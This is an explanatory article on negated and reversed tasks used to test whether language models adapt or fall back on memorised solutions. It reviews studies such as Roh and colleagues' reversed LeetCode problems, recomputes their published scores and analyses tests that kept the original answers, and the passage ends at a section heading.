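# Negated and reversed tasks as tests of language models: do models adapt or repeat the familiar solution?

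## What these tests change and how to read the answers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Current models answer exam questions, solve logic puzzles and write working software. Negated and reversed tasks test how they arrive at such answers. A researcher picks a task that a model can already do, changes it so that a different answer becomes correct, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. The original task and the altered task make up a test pair. They often differ by a single word, such as "fewest" in place of "most" or an added "not".

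Testing in pairs makes sense because a model can answer a well-known problem correctly in two ways. It may work out the answer from the text of the problem, or it may reproduce an answer that accompanied the same or a very similar problem in its training data. The output looks the same either way. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, compare reproducing an answer to the performance of a student who has practised for an exam without understanding the principles, and who does well on the practised problems but badly on slightly changed ones.

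A test is contaminated when its problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to rule out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *REVERSEMATH* that many widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) stay the same while people discuss them online, and that some end up in training data. Outsiders usually can't check, because most models' training data isn't public. A model can also learn a standard solution without the exact problem appearing in its training data. Textbooks and websites contain thousands of exercises that ask for a maximum, for example, and a model can learn the usual way of solving that whole type. An archetype is a familiar type of problem together with its standard solution.

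Models can use both recall and reasoning. In an early study of altered tasks, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals, which suggests that they combine some general skill with habits tied to the usual rules. Xie and colleagues found that as they trained models on a set of logic puzzles, the models memorised more of the set and also got better at puzzles outside it.

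Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought. Researchers can inspect the chain as well as the final answer, and sometimes only the chain shows that the model carried over a solution from the familiar task.

### The kinds of alteration

| Kind | Original task | Changed version |
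|---|---|---|
| Rewording | How many of these passengers are over 60? | A museum lets in visitors over 60 for free. How many of these visitors pay nothing? |
| Complement | Count the passengers over 60. | Count the passengers who are 60 or under. |
| Flipped objective | Find the shortest route between two towns. | Find the longest route between them that visits no town twice. |
| Exchange of given and unknown | Four pens cost 3 euros each. What is the total? | Pens cost 3 euros each and the total is 12 euros. How many pens are there? |
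| Inserted "not" | What is the capital of Spain? | What is not the capital of Spain? |
| One changed condition | Can 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons all become one colour? | Can 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons all become one colour? |

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) borrows a puzzle from the puzzle literature about an island of chameleons in three colours. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must have started as a multiple of three.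 The counts 13, 15 and 17 differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. If the 13 is changed to 15, this argument is unnecessary, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after fifteen meetings all of them are maroon.

Tests that swap a given with the unknown are easy to produce in bulk. Zhao and colleagues hide one number in a mathematics problem, state the original answer as a fact, and ask for the hidden number. The new answer is known in advance, but the new problem may have several solutions or reveal the hidden number, so a second model checks each candidate for both faults.

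Rewording is the only change in the table that keeps the correct answer the same, so it works as a control. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the expected pattern: a small edit that alters the meaning should change a reasoning model's answer but not a memorising model's, while a paraphrase may make the memorising model fail but should not affect the reasoning model. The prediction about paraphrase is weaker, because a memorising model that recognises the type of problem under new wording can recall the old answer and be right.

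Rewording is more useful when applied to the altered task, as Malek and colleagues did. They replaced the chameleons with football fans, 31 for Spurs, 31 for Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The logic is the same as in the altered chameleon puzzle, but the text bears little resemblance to the famous one. If a model solves the fan version and fails the chameleon version, it can evidently do the reasoning, and something about the familiar wording interfered.

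### One example worked through

In *CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) reversed a programming exercise. The original task is to count the passengers over 60, and the altered task is to count those who are 60 or under. For three passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the answer changes from 2 to 1.

A model shows genuine adaptation when its solution carries out the altered task in full, here by counting everyone aged 60 or less and returning 1. It shows reversion when it gives the original task's answer or solution instead, here by still counting the passengers over 60 and returning 2. A model that returns 0 or 3, or writes a program that crashes, has made some other error, which provides little evidence about memory.

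A model may also adapt partially, changing some steps to fit the altered task and leaving others as they were. Counting has too few steps to show this clearly, but a task with two steps can. The passengers are now aged 75, 92, 40 and 22. The original task is to keep those over 60 and report the oldest, which gives 92. The altered task is to keep those who are 60 or under and report the youngest, which gives 22. A model that changes only the age limit reports 40, and one that changes only "oldest" to "youngest" reports 75. These four answers differ only because of the ages chosen. Without the 22-year-old, a model that changed only the age limit would still report 40, but that would also be the correct answer.

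A right answer does not guarantee that a model has adapted, so grading only final answers can count flawed reasoning as a success. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the altered chameleon puzzle. According to Malek and colleagues, it reused the original puzzle's argument about multiples of three, found that the argument no longer ruled the outcome out, and concluded that the outcome was possible. But the absence of one obstacle does not prove that the outcome can be reached, and o1 gave no sequence of meetings that would reach it.

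### Two measures

Let S be the number of test pairs whose original task the model solved. Among those pairs, let C be the number whose altered task it also solved, and R the number on which it reverted. Then:

accuracy on altered tasks = C / S

reversion rate = R / S

Measuring accuracy and reversion rate only on altered tasks whose originals the model solved excludes problems it could not do anyway. Suppose a model solves 80 originals out of 100. On the 80 altered versions, it gives 40 correct answers, repeats the original answer 30 times and makes 10 other errors. Its accuracy on altered tasks is 50 per cent and its reversion rate is 37.5 per cent. A second model also solves 80 originals and gets 40 altered versions right, but it repeats the original answer only twice and makes 38 other errors, so its reversion rate is 2.5 per cent. Accuracy falls by the same amount for both models, but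 only the first often appears to be solving the original task instead of the altered one.

Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as accuracy on the original puzzles multiplied by (1 − consistency ratio). The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. Both imaginary models score 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The score is a good measure of how fragile a model's successes are, but it cannot distinguish a repeated answer from a new mistake.

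Chance also causes some of the fall in accuracy. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may solve a certain type of problem only half the time. If we keep only the pairs whose original it happened to solve, it will still fail about half of the altered versions, even if it has memorized nothing. Running each task several times reduces this problem, and Zhao and colleagues draw ten responses to each task.

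The two correct answers must also differ, or the test cannot detect reversion. If the first list included another passenger, aged exactly 60, two passengers would be over 60 and two would be 60 or under, so a model that ignored the change would get full marks. Xie and colleagues built their puzzle generator to guarantee a new solution after each change to a puzzle's logic, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, imposed the same condition on their altered mathematics problems.

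Even when the changed task has a different correct answer from the original, a model can give the original answer by chance. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is the original answer, so a model that guesses at random has a reversion rate of about 50 per cent. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of arithmetic under changed rules, compares how often models fall back on standard arithmetic with the rate expected by chance. Without such a comparison, a reversion rate on questions with only a few possible answers deserves little weight.

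### Five explanations of a failure

A researcher can observe reversion without knowing why it happened. When a model fails an altered task, there are five possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same failure.

1. A familiar solution took over. This is archetype override, a phrase that Roh and colleagues introduced: a stock solution displaced the altered instruction. The best evidence for it is a solution that contains steps which only the original needs, from a model that can solve the altered task in unfamiliar dress. A fixed association with a word can have a similar effect. In the logic puzzles of Xie and colleagues, knights tell the truth and knaves lie. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied, the models they had trained on the puzzles scored close to zero. The researchers suggest that a built-in idea of knights as honest may have led the models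 to disregard the new definition.

2. The model took the change for a slip by the user. Jang and colleagues told reasoning models outright that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, the old game of moving discs between three pegs. In one example the model treated that sentence as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. The researchers call this pattern "Input Distrust". I would not be a failure of logic in the ordinary sense, since people do mistype famous puzzles, but it is a failure to follow the instruction. A comprehension check helps here. Wu and colleagues asked models working in base 9 which number comes next after a given one, a question far easier than the main task and impossible to get right throughout in base 10. Success shows that the model can take in the changed rule. It does not show that the model will stick to it.

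3. The model processed the word "not" too weakly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found models that answer "Madrid" both to the question about the capital of Spain and to its negation. They traced such repetitions to an internal signal that pushes the original answer down, sometimes not far enough. No stock method of solution needs to be involved. A change of phrasing can help to tell this apart from archetype override: if a model fails on "not over 60" and succeeds on "60 or under", the trouble probably lies with the negation.

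4. The altered task is harder, or ill-defined. Computers find shortest routes quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds the longest route without repeated towns on every large map. A model that does worse after that flip may simply have met a harder problem, and Wu and colleagues accordingly blame a fall in performance on habit only where the two versions are similarly hard. An added "not" can also blur the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives the example of "Is it not correct that...?", which can sound like an invitation to say yes. Faulty alterations are common enough to need weeding out: Jang and colleagues had a language model write 450 variants of competition problems and kept 34 after checking.

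5. The test itself is wrong. Programming benchmarks usually run a model's program and compare its output with a stored answer. If someone reverses the task and forgets to update that answer, the result is a misaligned test, an automatic check that still expects the original answer. With the passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the check would reject a program that correctly returns 1 and accept one that ignores the change and returns 2. Accuracy would then go up with every reversion, and a low score could come from a model that had followed the altered instruction perfectly.

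## Programming problems with the goal reversed

The exercise about passengers over 60 comes from a larger study of programming. Roh and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 100 problems in seven ways, then tested nine models on the originals and the rewrites. They took the problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects exercises from several programming practice websites, and used only those from LeetCode. A typical problem describes a task in a paragraph, works through one or two examples and asks for a short program. The researchers checked each program against stored answers.

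LeetCode problems suit a test of memory because the site publishes a worked solution and users' own solutions next to each problem, so a model may have been trained on many correct programs for a task before it is asked to reverse it. The nine models date from early 2025 or before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most original problems, 95 and 90 respectively. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they had no access to them.

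Five of the seven rewrites should not change the correct answer. They retell the problem as a story, turn it into a game, move it to a new setting, add irrelevant conditions, or make the examples harder to read. The other two are negations. A "hard" negation reverses the goal, so that a maximum becomes a minimum or "include" becomes "exclude". A "soft" negation is meant to be milder, such as replacing "increasing" with "non-decreasing", which differs only in allowing neighbouring numbers to be equal.

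In practice, soft and hard negations overlap. One soft negation changes "divides" to "does not divide", which fully reverses the condition, and an exercise about a grid of numbers appears in both categories with the same altered task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how much of the original each kind of rewrite preserved, on a scale from 0 to 10. Stories averaged 8.89, soft negations 2.56 and hard negations 1.83. A reversed task should get a low rating, but the scale has a single band, from 1 to 3, for rewrites that alter the core task and add substantial confusion, so a low rating doesn't distinguish a clean reversal from a garbled one.

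Garbling was a real risk because the rewriting was done by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the nine under test. It solved 19 of the 100 original problems. Changing "maximum" to "minimum" is easy, but every worked example then needs a new answer, which the rewriter has to find by solving the altered problem. The instructions for soft negation increased the risk by telling the rewriter to keep the examples and adjust them as little as possible, which is bad advice whenever the change affects the answer.

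### Scores that do not add up

Roh and colleagues report that, on the hard negations, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.0 to 42.6 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.0 to 15.0 per cent. They conclude that language models have a blind spot for inverted goals. These percentages contradict other figures in the same table, so they are worth checking before asking whether the tests measured such a blind spot.

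The table also splits each score by difficulty, into problems that LeetCode labels easy, medium and hard. (To avoid confusion with hard negation, "difficult" stands for LeetCode's "hard" below.) The scores on the originals move in steps of about 3, 2 and 6 percentage points, as they would with 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 difficult problems. The overall score should then be

overall = (33 × easy + 50 × medium + 17 × difficult) / 100

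For the original problems, this formula gives the published overall score of all nine models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 33 easy, 49 medium and 13 difficult problems, for a total of 95.

On the hard negations, the formula gives a different result. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 9 easy problems (27.3 per cent), 9 medium ones (18 per cent) and 4 difficult ones (23.5 per cent), or 22 per cent overall instead of 42.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 2 easy problems, 1 medium one and 1 difficult one, or 4 per cent overall instead of 15.0.

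| Model | Originals solved | Hard negation, published (%) | Hard negation, recomputed (%) | Soft negation, published (%) | Soft negation, recomputed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 42.6 | 22 | 41.5 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 15.0 | 4 | 25.4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 5.7 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 43.2 | 21 | 40.6 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 14.0 | 2 | 5.7 | 1 |
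| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 47.2 | 25 | 46.9 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 36.9 | 18 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 21.2 | 7 | 22.5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 8.3 | 1 | 29.4 | 11 |

The published totals for the negations are inconsistent with the group scores, however the 100 problems are divided. An average must lie between the lowest and highest scores it combines, but all eighteen totals are higher than the best of their three group scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's total, for example, is higher than its best group score of 27.3 per cent. DeepSeek-14B passed nothing in any group of soft negations but has a total of 1.1 per cent. A smaller discrepancy is that DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 25 per cent on medium problems would mean it passed 12.5 out of 50.

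The totals may be the share of individual tests passed, while the group scores are the share of whole problems solved. A program that passes one of its two tests would then raise the total without raising any group score. That would explain DeepSeek-14B's 1.1 per cent. It would also explain totals such as 97.37 per cent elsewhere in the paper, which no model can score on 100 problems marked right or wrong. If the totals were calculated this way, the fall from 95.0 to 42.6 compares a share of problems with a share of tests.

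The error changes one of the paper's findings. When recomputed, Llama 3.1 8B's overall score fell from 19 per cent to 11 under soft negation. Its scores fell on easy and medium problems and stayed level on difficult ones. The paper reports an improvement from 19.0 to 29.4 per cent, which the researchers try to explain by how the model handled the altered text.

Roh and colleagues give another range, 0 to 17 per cent, in their discussion of hard negation. It does not match the published totals (5.7 to 47.2 per cent), the group scores (0 to 33.3) or the recomputed totals (1 to 25).

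Correcting the arithmetic makes the models look worse, but many of these marks were themselves wrong, so the corrected results do not necessarily strengthen the case that the models cannot reverse a goal.

### Tests that kept the old answer

Roh and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned tests were pervasive in the hard negations and that the scores do not reflect what the models can do. Their examples show how serious the problem was.

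LeetCode's *number of senior citizens* problem asks how many passengers are over 60. For three passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the hard negation should change the answer from 2 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-14B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all wrote programs that counted passengers aged 60 or under and returned 1. All three failed because the stored answer was still 2. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, still counted passengers over 60, returned 2 and passed.

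The same thing happened with an exercise on sums of squares. The original task is to add up the squares of the elements whose position in a list divides the list's length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, positions 1, 2 and 4 divide the length of 4, so the answer is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. The altered task uses the positions that do not divide the length. Only position 3 qualifies, so the answer is 9. Llama 3.1 8B returned 9 and failed, because the test's expected answer was 21. DeepSeek-14B returned 21, the answer to the original task, and passed.

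A third exercise was graded differently for different models. In LeetCode's *number of beautiful pairs*, the task is to count the beautiful pairs in a list of numbers. A pair is beautiful if the first digit of the earlier number and the last digit of the later one are coprime, meaning no whole number above 1 divides both. The altered task is to count the pairs that are not beautiful. One test used the list 30, 72, 9, 96, 82, which has ten pairs. The digits share a factor of 3 in three of them (30 with 9, 30 with 96, and 9 with 96), so the original answer is 7 and the altered answer is 3.

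Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both returned 3, but Llama passed because its test correctly expected 3, while Gemini failed because its test expected 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-14B reverted to the solution for the original task, returned 7, and also failed against an expected value of 0. Zero is the answer to neither the original task nor the reversed one, so no correct program for either could have passed the test given to Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Ranking the models on this exercise would be meaningless because only Llama had a valid test.

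The table below sorts these cases, with two more that come up later, by what the model did and what the test expected.

| What the model did | Test expected the original answer | Test expected the altered answer | Test expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | **Failed:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-14B on senior citizens (1 against 2); Llama 3.1 8B on sum of squares (9 against 21) | **Passed:** Llama 3.1 8B on beautiful pairs (3) | **Failed:** Gemini 2.5 Flash on beautiful pairs (3 against 0) |
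| Reverted | **Passed:** Qwen2.5-Coder on senior citizens (2); DeepSeek-14B on sum of squares (21); Gemini 2.5 Flash on maximum OR (30) and on extra characters | No example given | **Failed:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-14B on beautiful pairs (7 against 0) |

Four of the six programs that reverted passed, but only one of the six that adapted did. The grading therefore mostly rewarded the wrong behaviour in these examples. The researchers picked them to illustrate the problem, so the proportions can't be generalised to the other altered tasks.

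This makes the totals impossible to interpret, even after the correction. If every stored answer for the hard negations still belonged to the original task, each pass would be a reversion. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 25 passes, would have reverted most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 4 times. But Qwen2.5-Coder would be the best of the nine models at reversing a goal, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of the worst, if every stored answer was correct for the altered task. The stored answers are a mixture, since the beautiful pairs problem had at least one updated answer and the senior citizens problem had none. Roh and colleagues don't report how many tests were misaligned, so the scores can't be converted into either an accuracy on altered tasks or a reversion rate.

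### Flips that spoil the task

Some problems stop making sense when the goal is reversed, and others become so easy that they test nothing, so updating the stored answers would not have repaired every problem.

In LeetCode's *extra characters in a string*, a program is given a string of letters and a small dictionary, and must cover as much of the string as possible with dictionary words that don't overlap. The answer is the number of letters left over. For "leetscode", with the dictionary "leet", "code" and "leetcode", the best choice is "leet" and "code", which leaves only the "s", so the answer is 1. (Roh and colleagues credit this minimum to the word "leetcode", which does not occur in the string.) Finding the minimum takes some care because a word that fits early in the string may block a longer one later. The usual method is dynamic programming, in which the program finds the best result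 for the first letter, then for the first two letters, and so on, using the earlier results at each step.

In the hard negation, the goal is to maximize the number of leftover letters. Using no words leaves all 9 letters. This works for every string and dictionary, so a complete solution just returns the length of the string. However, LeetCode's problem statement calls for breaking the string into one or more words. If at least one word is required, the best choice is a single four-letter word, which leaves 5 letters. Reversing the goal therefore makes the problem ambiguous and removes most of the need for an algorithm.

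Bitwise OR problems have a similar ambiguity. The bitwise OR of two numbers compares them in binary notation and writes a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 9 is 1001, so their OR is 1101, which is 13. LeetCode's *maximum or* allows a program to double numbers from a list up to k times and asks for the largest OR it can reach. With the list 12, 9 and one doubling, there are three possibilities:

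- Double the 9 to 18, and the OR of 12 and 18 is 30.
- Double the 12 to 24, and the OR of 24 and 9 is 25.
- Double nothing, and the OR stays at 13.

The maximum is 30. Roh and colleagues summarise the altered task as minimising the OR "after k operations". If the doubling is compulsory, the minimum is 25. If it is optional, as in the original, the minimum is 13. A careful test would avoid inputs on which the two readings give different answers. LeetCode's second example, the list 8, 1, 2 with two doublings, would have worked. Doubling the 2 twice makes it 8, and the OR of 8, 1 and 8 is 9, which is the minimum whether or not the doublings are compulsory.

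That example also shows that this flip makes the task harder. Using every doubling on a single number always gives the largest OR, because it moves a 1 bit as far left as possible, so the program only has to try each number in turn. But a doubling helps minimise the OR when it moves a 1 bit to a position where another number already has one. With the list 1, 1, 2 and up to two doublings, the best choice is to double both 1s, which makes every number 2 and the OR 2. A program that uses both doublings on one number gets 7 at best. So a model that kept the familiar method and only replaced "max" with "min" would write a wrong program, and a model that saw the difficulty would need a new idea. A model could fail because it kept the old method or because it couldn't find a new one, without having ignored the instruction in either case.

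The wording of soft negations is another source of ambiguity. The instructions to the rewriter suggest "non-minimum" as a replacement for "minimum". In the list 2, 5, 9, the minimum is 2, but 5 and 9 are both non-minimum, so a model can't tell from the phrase which one to return.

One of the paper's examples leaves the altered task undefined. The original problem gives a square grid of numbers in which one number appears twice and another is missing, and asks for both. Roh and colleagues say the negated version could ask for the numbers that appear once, "or other complex logical reversals". Under the first reading, a program built to return two numbers would have to return seven for a nine-cell grid. DeepSeek-14B's program crashed on this exercise. The researchers take the crash as a sign that reversed goals on difficult problems exceed the model's capacity. The altered problem could equally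 have been unclear, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the exact text.

### A partial adaptation that gives the right answer

The paper's main example of partial adaptation is a program for LeetCode's *sum in a matrix* that actually computes the correct altered answer. The program starts with a grid of numbers and a score of zero. In each round, it removes the largest number from each row and adds the highest of those numbers to the score. It stops when the grid is empty.

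The altered task reverses all three steps. Each round removes the smallest number from each row, finds the lowest of the removed numbers, and subtracts it from the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that found the lowest of the removed numbers and subtracted it, but still removed the largest number from each row. Roh and colleagues count this as an incomplete reversal, and the program failed its test.

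LeetCode's own example has the rows 7, 2, 1; 6, 4, 2; 6, 5, 3; and 3, 2, 1. The altered task proceeds as follows:

| Round | Smallest left in each row | Lowest of these | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 7, 6, 6, 3 | 3 | −6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's program removes the same three groups in the opposite order: 7, 6, 6 and 3 in the first round, then 2, 4, 5 and 2, then 1, 2, 3 and 1. It subtracts 3, then 2, then 1, and also ends at −6.

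This is true of every grid, because all rows in a grid have the same length. A program that removes the smallest numbers first compares the smallest number from each row, then the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. One that removes the largest first makes the same comparisons in reverse order. Since the score is a sum, the order doesn't matter, and no test of the final score can show which order a program used. The other two changes do affect the score. On this grid, a program that changed only the addition would return −15, one that changed only "highest" to "lowest" would return 6, and one that changed nothing would return 15.

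The label accurately describes the steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably carried the first step over from the familiar solution. But the code fragment in the paper gives the right result, so the failure must have another cause. A stored answer of 15 would explain it, as would a fault in code that the paper does not print.

Under hard negation, four models failed the same exercise, which Roh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of inverting a procedure with several steps. DeepSeek-14B did waver, writing "Wait, no..." after it had listed the three reversed steps correctly. Yet its code added up the minima and returned the negative of the total, which is equivalent to subtracting each minimum from zero. The fragment doesn't show how it found the minima, so it may have gone wrong there. But the test may have been wrong for all four models, so their failures on this one exercise are weak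 evidence of a shared weakness.

### Why a model might solve the original anyway

Roh and colleagues' clearest cases of archetype override both involve Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was told to minimise the OR of 12 and 9 but returned the maximum, 30. It was also asked to maximise the leftover letters in "leetscode", but it wrote a dynamic program for the minimum and described it that way in a code comment. The researchers suggest that in the OR problem the model had learned the familiar pattern too well.

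For "leetscode", the evidence that the model repeated the familiar solution is fairly good. The program contains an entire mechanism that only the original task needs. The model probably didn't lack the ability to solve the altered task, since a solution fits on one line and the model solved 95 of the 100 originals. Either it produced the familiar solution without registering the change, or it registered the odd request and discounted it. Few people would want to leave as many letters uncovered as possible, so a model might reasonably interpret the request as a typing error. A remark to that effect in its full chain of thought could settle the question.

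The problem text may also have pointed to the old answer. The test on which Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 30 is the first worked example on LeetCode's page, followed by an explanation of why the answer is 30. This exercise is one of the soft negations, for which the rewriter was told to keep the examples. If the example was kept, the prompt contained a request for the minimum followed by a demonstration of the maximum. The model could have resolved that contradiction by following the example, without any memory of LeetCode.

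Function names can give a similar hint. LeetCode problems usually come with starter code that fixes the name of the main function. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program for the game version of the senior-citizen exercise still calls its function "countSeniors", so at least some rewrites seem to have kept the old name. If a reversed problem keeps a name like "maximumOr", the name conflicts with the instruction to minimise.

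A better experiment could easily separate these influences by giving the same flipped task with the old example, with a corrected example and with no example, and by replacing the function's name with a neutral one. If a model still returned the maximum with a corrected example and a neutral name, memory would be a much more likely cause. Giving the flipped task in an unfamiliar setting, as with the football fans in place of chameleons, would then show whether the model could do it at all.

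### How much of the loss came from rewriting

The study's five rewordings serve as a rough control. If a model does badly on problems that Llama 3.1 8B merely retold, reversed goals can't explain all of its losses on the negations.

The published totals for the rewordings have the same fault as those for the negations and also need recomputing from the group scores. In the published totals, most models scored higher when the problems were retold as stories, and the researchers conclude that a narrative often helps. In the recomputed totals, only two of the nine models improved, Qwen2.5-Coder from 59 to 61 and Llama 3.1 8B from 19 to 22. On average, the nine models solved about 67 of the original problems, 59 of the story versions, and between 11 and 12 of the hundred problems in each negated set.

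Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 94 of the stories, compared with 95 of the originals. Rewriting alone hardly affected it, so its fall to 22 on the hard negations must come from the reversed goals, from tasks that the reversal spoiled, or from misaligned tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, solved only 41 of the stories, compared with 90 of the originals, although the correct answers should have stayed the same.

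Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the game version of the senior-citizen exercise because it misread the input format, though it handled the reversed condition correctly. Each passenger is a string of fifteen characters: ten for a telephone number, one for gender, two for age and two for a seat. On the original problem, the model read the age from the right place. On the game version, its program started one character too late and combined the second digit of the age with the first digit of the seat. Applied to the original three passengers, it would read the ages 75, 92 and 40 as 52, 21 and 1, and count no one over 60.

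The other failure came from a change of setting. The goal of the original problem is to find the fewest increases of 1 to a list of numbers so that every three neighbouring numbers include at least one that reaches a given threshold. The rewrite turned the numbers into the priorities of tasks in a schedule. For the priorities 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 and a threshold of 4, raising the 3 by one and the last 2 by two is enough, so the answer is 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet restated the condition about three neighbours correctly but then wrote a program that raised every task to the threshold, which took 13 increases. The goal had not changed here, and the program was too crude. If the problem had been a negation, a correct restatement followed by a wrong program might have looked like evidence of override.

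Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet included explanatory comments in its programs for the original problems but not for the game versions. They propose that writing comments may make a model's reasoning more reliable. They ran no trial in which the model had to write comments, so something in the rewritten text could instead have caused both the missing comments and the mistakes.

Faulty marking may have affected the rewordings as well. One exercise is to count the pairs in a list that add up to less than a target, and the reworded version is about salaries and a bonus threshold. For the list −1, 1, 2, 3, 1 and a target of 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder got the correct answer, 3, while DeepSeek-14B's program returned 0. One cause the researchers suggest is that the test may have required the new variable names while the program used the old ones. The rewritten conditions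 are also suspect. Problems with "irrelevant" additions averaged only 3.82 on the preservation scale, so many of the additions were probably relevant.

### Whether any model reversed its reasoning

On hard negation, Roh and colleagues conclude that no model "consistently demonstrated reasoning reversal". In their general conclusion, they make the stronger claim that models are unable to invert logical goals, but the paper's examples contradict it. Three models correctly reversed the senior-citizen exercise, Llama 3.1 8B reversed both exercises for which the paper shows that model's work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed the beautiful pairs problem.

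The weaker claim, that no model adapted consistently, may well be true. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the reversed goal on senior citizens and beautiful pairs but reverted to the familiar solution on maximum OR and "leetscode". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-14B each adapted on senior citizens and reverted on beautiful pairs. But judging consistency requires success rates, and the study's only rates come from tests that often marked adapted solutions as failures, so even a model that reversed every goal perfectly would have scored badly.

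The study does establish that some capable models of early 2025 sometimes solved the original task when instructed to do the opposite. The printed programs are good evidence of this, regardless of their test results. They also show that a model could do this on one exercise and follow the altered instruction on the next.

The results hint that models can edit a familiar solution more easily than they can abandon it. Every clear adaptation in the table involved a filter, a condition that decides which items to count or add. A programmer can reverse a filter by changing only one comparison, such as "greater than 60" to "at most 60". Gemini 2.5 Flash reverted on the two exercises that asked for a best value, where reversing the goal requires a different method. But models also reverted on all three filter exercises, and the altered versions of both best-value exercises were ambiguous, so these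 dozen hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

To fix the tests, someone has to write a correct program for each altered task and use it to compute new stored answers. The old solution has to fail at least one of the new tests, or the tests won't detect a model that reverts to it. Two people reading the altered text independently should also arrive at the same answers. Newer benchmarks, such as *UniCode* (2026), create new tests along with their altered problems. Roh and colleagues have released their altered problems, so others can still separate the spoiled tasks from the sound ones and rerun the models with correct answers.

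## Programming problems with one requirement changed and new tests written

Misaligned tests spoiled Roh and colleagues' results. Other researchers have avoided this problem by computing new answers for their altered tasks, starting with a 2022 study of Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI.

### Codex in 2022

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, gave Codex 115 Python exercises from the practice website HackerRank. It solved 111 with no worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then changed the objective of 20 exercises, and Codex solved 3 of the new versions. When they asked for the product of the elements in a set instead of the sum, Codex returned the program for the sum. They report that it often gave the original solution in its other failures too.

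Codex had very probably memorised some of these exercises. In a separate trial, the researchers took 88 exercises whose first sentence doesn't reveal the goal and gave Codex only that sentence. It wrote a complete, correct solution to 33 of them. In one prompt, the only information was that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program to calculate the average mark, which is the task in the HackerRank exercise, although nothing in the prompt suggests it.

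Karmakar and colleagues also wrote templates with interchangeable words. Some templates produce as many as 250 variants of a problem, which is too many to write answers for by hand, so the researchers compared Codex's output with that of a reference solution, a program known to be correct.

One template came from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex. The original problem combines two strings of 0s and 1s with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the digits differ. For 010 and 110, the answer is 100. Codex solved this version but failed when the operation was XNOR, which gives a 1 wherever the digits match (011 for the same strings), or NAND, which gives a 0 only where both digits are 1 (101).

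This could be archetype override, but the paper doesn't describe what the wrong programs returned. OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of Codex's training data, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the exact problem. The altered versions are also slightly harder, because Python has a symbol for XOR but not for NAND or XNOR. Codex also adapted well on a much more famous exercise, Fizz Buzz, in which a program checks numbers for divisibility by 3 and 5. Codex handled almost all other pairs of divisors, and its mistakes included reading "twenty-three" as a subtraction.

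### One small change to HumanEval

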